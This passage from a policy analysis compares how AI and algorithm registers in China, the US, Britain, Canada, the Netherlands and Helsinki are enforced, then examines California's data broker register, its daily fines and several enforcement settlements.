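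| Register | Legal penalty | Reader with power over the filer | Check before launch | Enforcer separate from filer | Known action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the regulator | Yes | Models adjusted; missing filings corrected |
| China, recommendation algorithms | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Missing filings corrected |
| United States | No | Yes | By the agency itself | Partly | Some systems stopped |
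| United Kingdom | No | Yes | Promise to publish only | No | None known |
| Canada | No | Yes | By the department, with some peer review | No | None known |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | No | Yes, the data protection authority | None known |
| Helsinki | No | None known | No | No | None known |

Legal penalties could explain most of the differences in the table. Chinese regulators can impose fines and do get missing filings corrected, while Helsinki, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands have no fines and no known enforcement. A legal duty to register can't explain the difference between Britain and China, which Pi and colleagues chose to compare partly because both make registration compulsory. But penalties don't explain why some US agencies stopped systems around the April 2026 deadline, since they faced no threat of a fine. China's fines are also too small to explain much without the added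 pressure of campaigns and app stores.

Power over the filer explains even less of the difference between the cases, since almost every register has a potential reader with such power. OMB, British spending officials and the Dutch data protection authority all have it, but none of them is known to have used it because of a register entry. The Small Business Administration's inspector general had less power, yet won concessions by comparing the inventory with what the agency was actually doing. That case suggests that it matters more whether somebody's job includes checking entries against reality. China's regulator also fits this explanation, because its officials test the generative models that companies file.

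The evidence is strongest for checks before launch, because China has two procedures that can be compared under the same regulator and political system. The CAC tests generative models before launch and sends back those that fail. But companies can file recommendation algorithms after launch, and no such filing is known to have changed how an algorithm treats people. The comparison is imperfect because officials can test a chatbot with a list of questions, whereas a ranking algorithm is harder to judge from outside, and the government may worry more about what chatbots say.

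Canada and Britain show that an early step isn't enough by itself. Canadian departments need no outside approval for their assessments, and British departments need only promise a record. An early check seems to work when somebody examines the system itself and can refuse to let it launch.

Separation between the filer and the enforcer also fits China, where companies file and the state enforces. In Britain and Canada, the government both files and enforces. Within the US, agencies' own AI officers control the labels and waivers, while auditors and inspectors general have exposed missing entries. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a counterexample, since it took four of its own high-impact systems out of use. So is the Dutch data protection authority, which is independent of the bodies that file but has no known case based on an entry. Separation may be more useful for catching missing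 entries than for changing systems.

These comparisons can't establish causes, because there are only a handful of cases and China's procedure for generative AI has all four features at once. It is also the only one of these systems in operation that covers private companies' products, so the effect of separation can't be distinguished from the effect of overseeing companies rather than public bodies. A Chinese company has little chance of resisting its regulator in court or in the press, which could explain its cooperation better than anything about the register.

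The EU should eventually provide a better test of whether penalties increase registration. Each member state can decide how far to fine its own public bodies, while the other registration rules will be almost the same everywhere. If cities in countries with fines register far more of their systems than similar cities elsewhere, that will be much stronger evidence that penalties work than a comparison between China and Helsinki.

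### California's data broker register

California is a useful comparison because it is a democracy that strictly enforces a duty to register. Its register covers data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The state's Delete Act requires brokers to register every January for the previous year's business. The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, runs the register and can fine a company $200 for each day it fails to register.

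Cybba, a Boston company, sells location data, internet activity and guesses about people's interests for targeted advertising. It missed the 31 January 2025 registration deadline and registered only after CalPrivacy contacted it. CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of Cybba, Inc* (2026) covers the 262 days from 1 February to 20 October 2025, and at $200 a day the fine came to $52,400. The agency announced the fine in August 2026. Cybba was the fourteenth broker penalised for failing to register, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins* (2026). In September, CalPrivacy (2026) announced a $36,400 fine for SalesIntel Research.

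The daily fine makes registering cheaper than staying unregistered for most companies that expect to get caught. The annual fee in 2026 was $6,000, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, so 30 days of fines cost as much as a year's registration. The same daily rate applies to false entries, including honest mistakes. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) says the agency has already brought several cases over reporting errors. From 2028, brokers will also need an independent audit every three years.

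Coverage appears to have improved. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* reports 459 registered brokers in spring 2025, more than 540 by December and more than 575 by February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Sees Surge in Data Broker Sign-Ups* (2026) describes a steady rise after the agency set up a special enforcement team. The team probably contributed, but a new system for deleting personal data started in January 2026 and may also have drawn companies' attention to the law.

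The register was far from complete before this. In April 2025, *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, combined the registers of four states. It identified 750 groups of brokers, of which 291 had not registered in California. Some may not have met California's definition of a data broker, and the two organizations asked the states to investigate. Their comparison gave regulators names to check, whereas capture-recapture produces only an estimated number.

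California has three of the four features: a penalty, a reader with power over the companies, and an enforcer separate from them. It lacks the fourth, a test that brokers must pass before they start selling data. The state's experience therefore suggests that enforcing a duty to register requires neither checks before launch nor an authoritarian government. The agency only has to show that a company was a data broker and didn't register on time.

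That is easier to show for a broker than for an algorithm inside a benefits office. Brokers have to advertise to find customers, so an investigator can often identify one from its website, but Norhaven's selector has no customers. Fines also make more sense for companies. Under California's rule, Norhaven would owe $73,000 if it listed its selector a year late. Its residents would ultimately pay the fine, and the software could go on stopping people's benefits.

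The fines are also a poor guide to harm, because they depend on how many days a company went unregistered, not on what it sold. Datamasters, a Texas company, offered lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions. The Alzheimer's list alone had about 435,000 postal addresses. Datamasters was fined $45,000 for 225 days. Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown* reports that the financial data company S&P Global was fined $62,600 at the same time for registering late.

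Still, the missing registration in the Datamasters case led to a change in the company's conduct as well as a fine. CalPrivacy's *In the Matter of Rickenbacher Data LLC d/b/a Datamasters* (2025) recounts that the company first denied doing business in California. Investigators then confronted it with a spreadsheet from its website advertising records on more than 200,000 students in the state. In the settlement, Datamasters agreed to stop selling Californians' data and to delete any it had bought. But investigators found the evidence on the company's website, not in the register, and the order doesn't protect people with Alzheimer's in other states.

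Other settlements require less change. Cybba may keep selling personal data as long as it registers, publishes figures on privacy requests and deletes data when people ask. The toughest order, in CalPrivacy's *Background Alert, Inc* (2025), required a broker to shut down for three years or pay $50,000, also for failing to register.

In August 2026 the agency brought its first case against a broker for both registering late and breaching the state's general privacy law. LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, had required people to give part of their Social Security number before they could stop it from selling their data. CalPrivacy (2026) announced a payment of $116,490 and a change to the company's practices. The agency needed the privacy law to act on the demand for Social Security numbers because the Delete Act's registration duty did not forbid it. Nothing in the announcement suggests that investigators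 learned of the demand from a register entry.

Registration does have one direct benefit for the public in California. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a state website to send a single request asking every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers had to start processing the requests in August. About 242,000 people signed up in the first eight weeks. An unregistered broker doesn't receive these requests, so registering it gives people a new power over it. None of the AI registers offers a comparable way to act on every entry at once.
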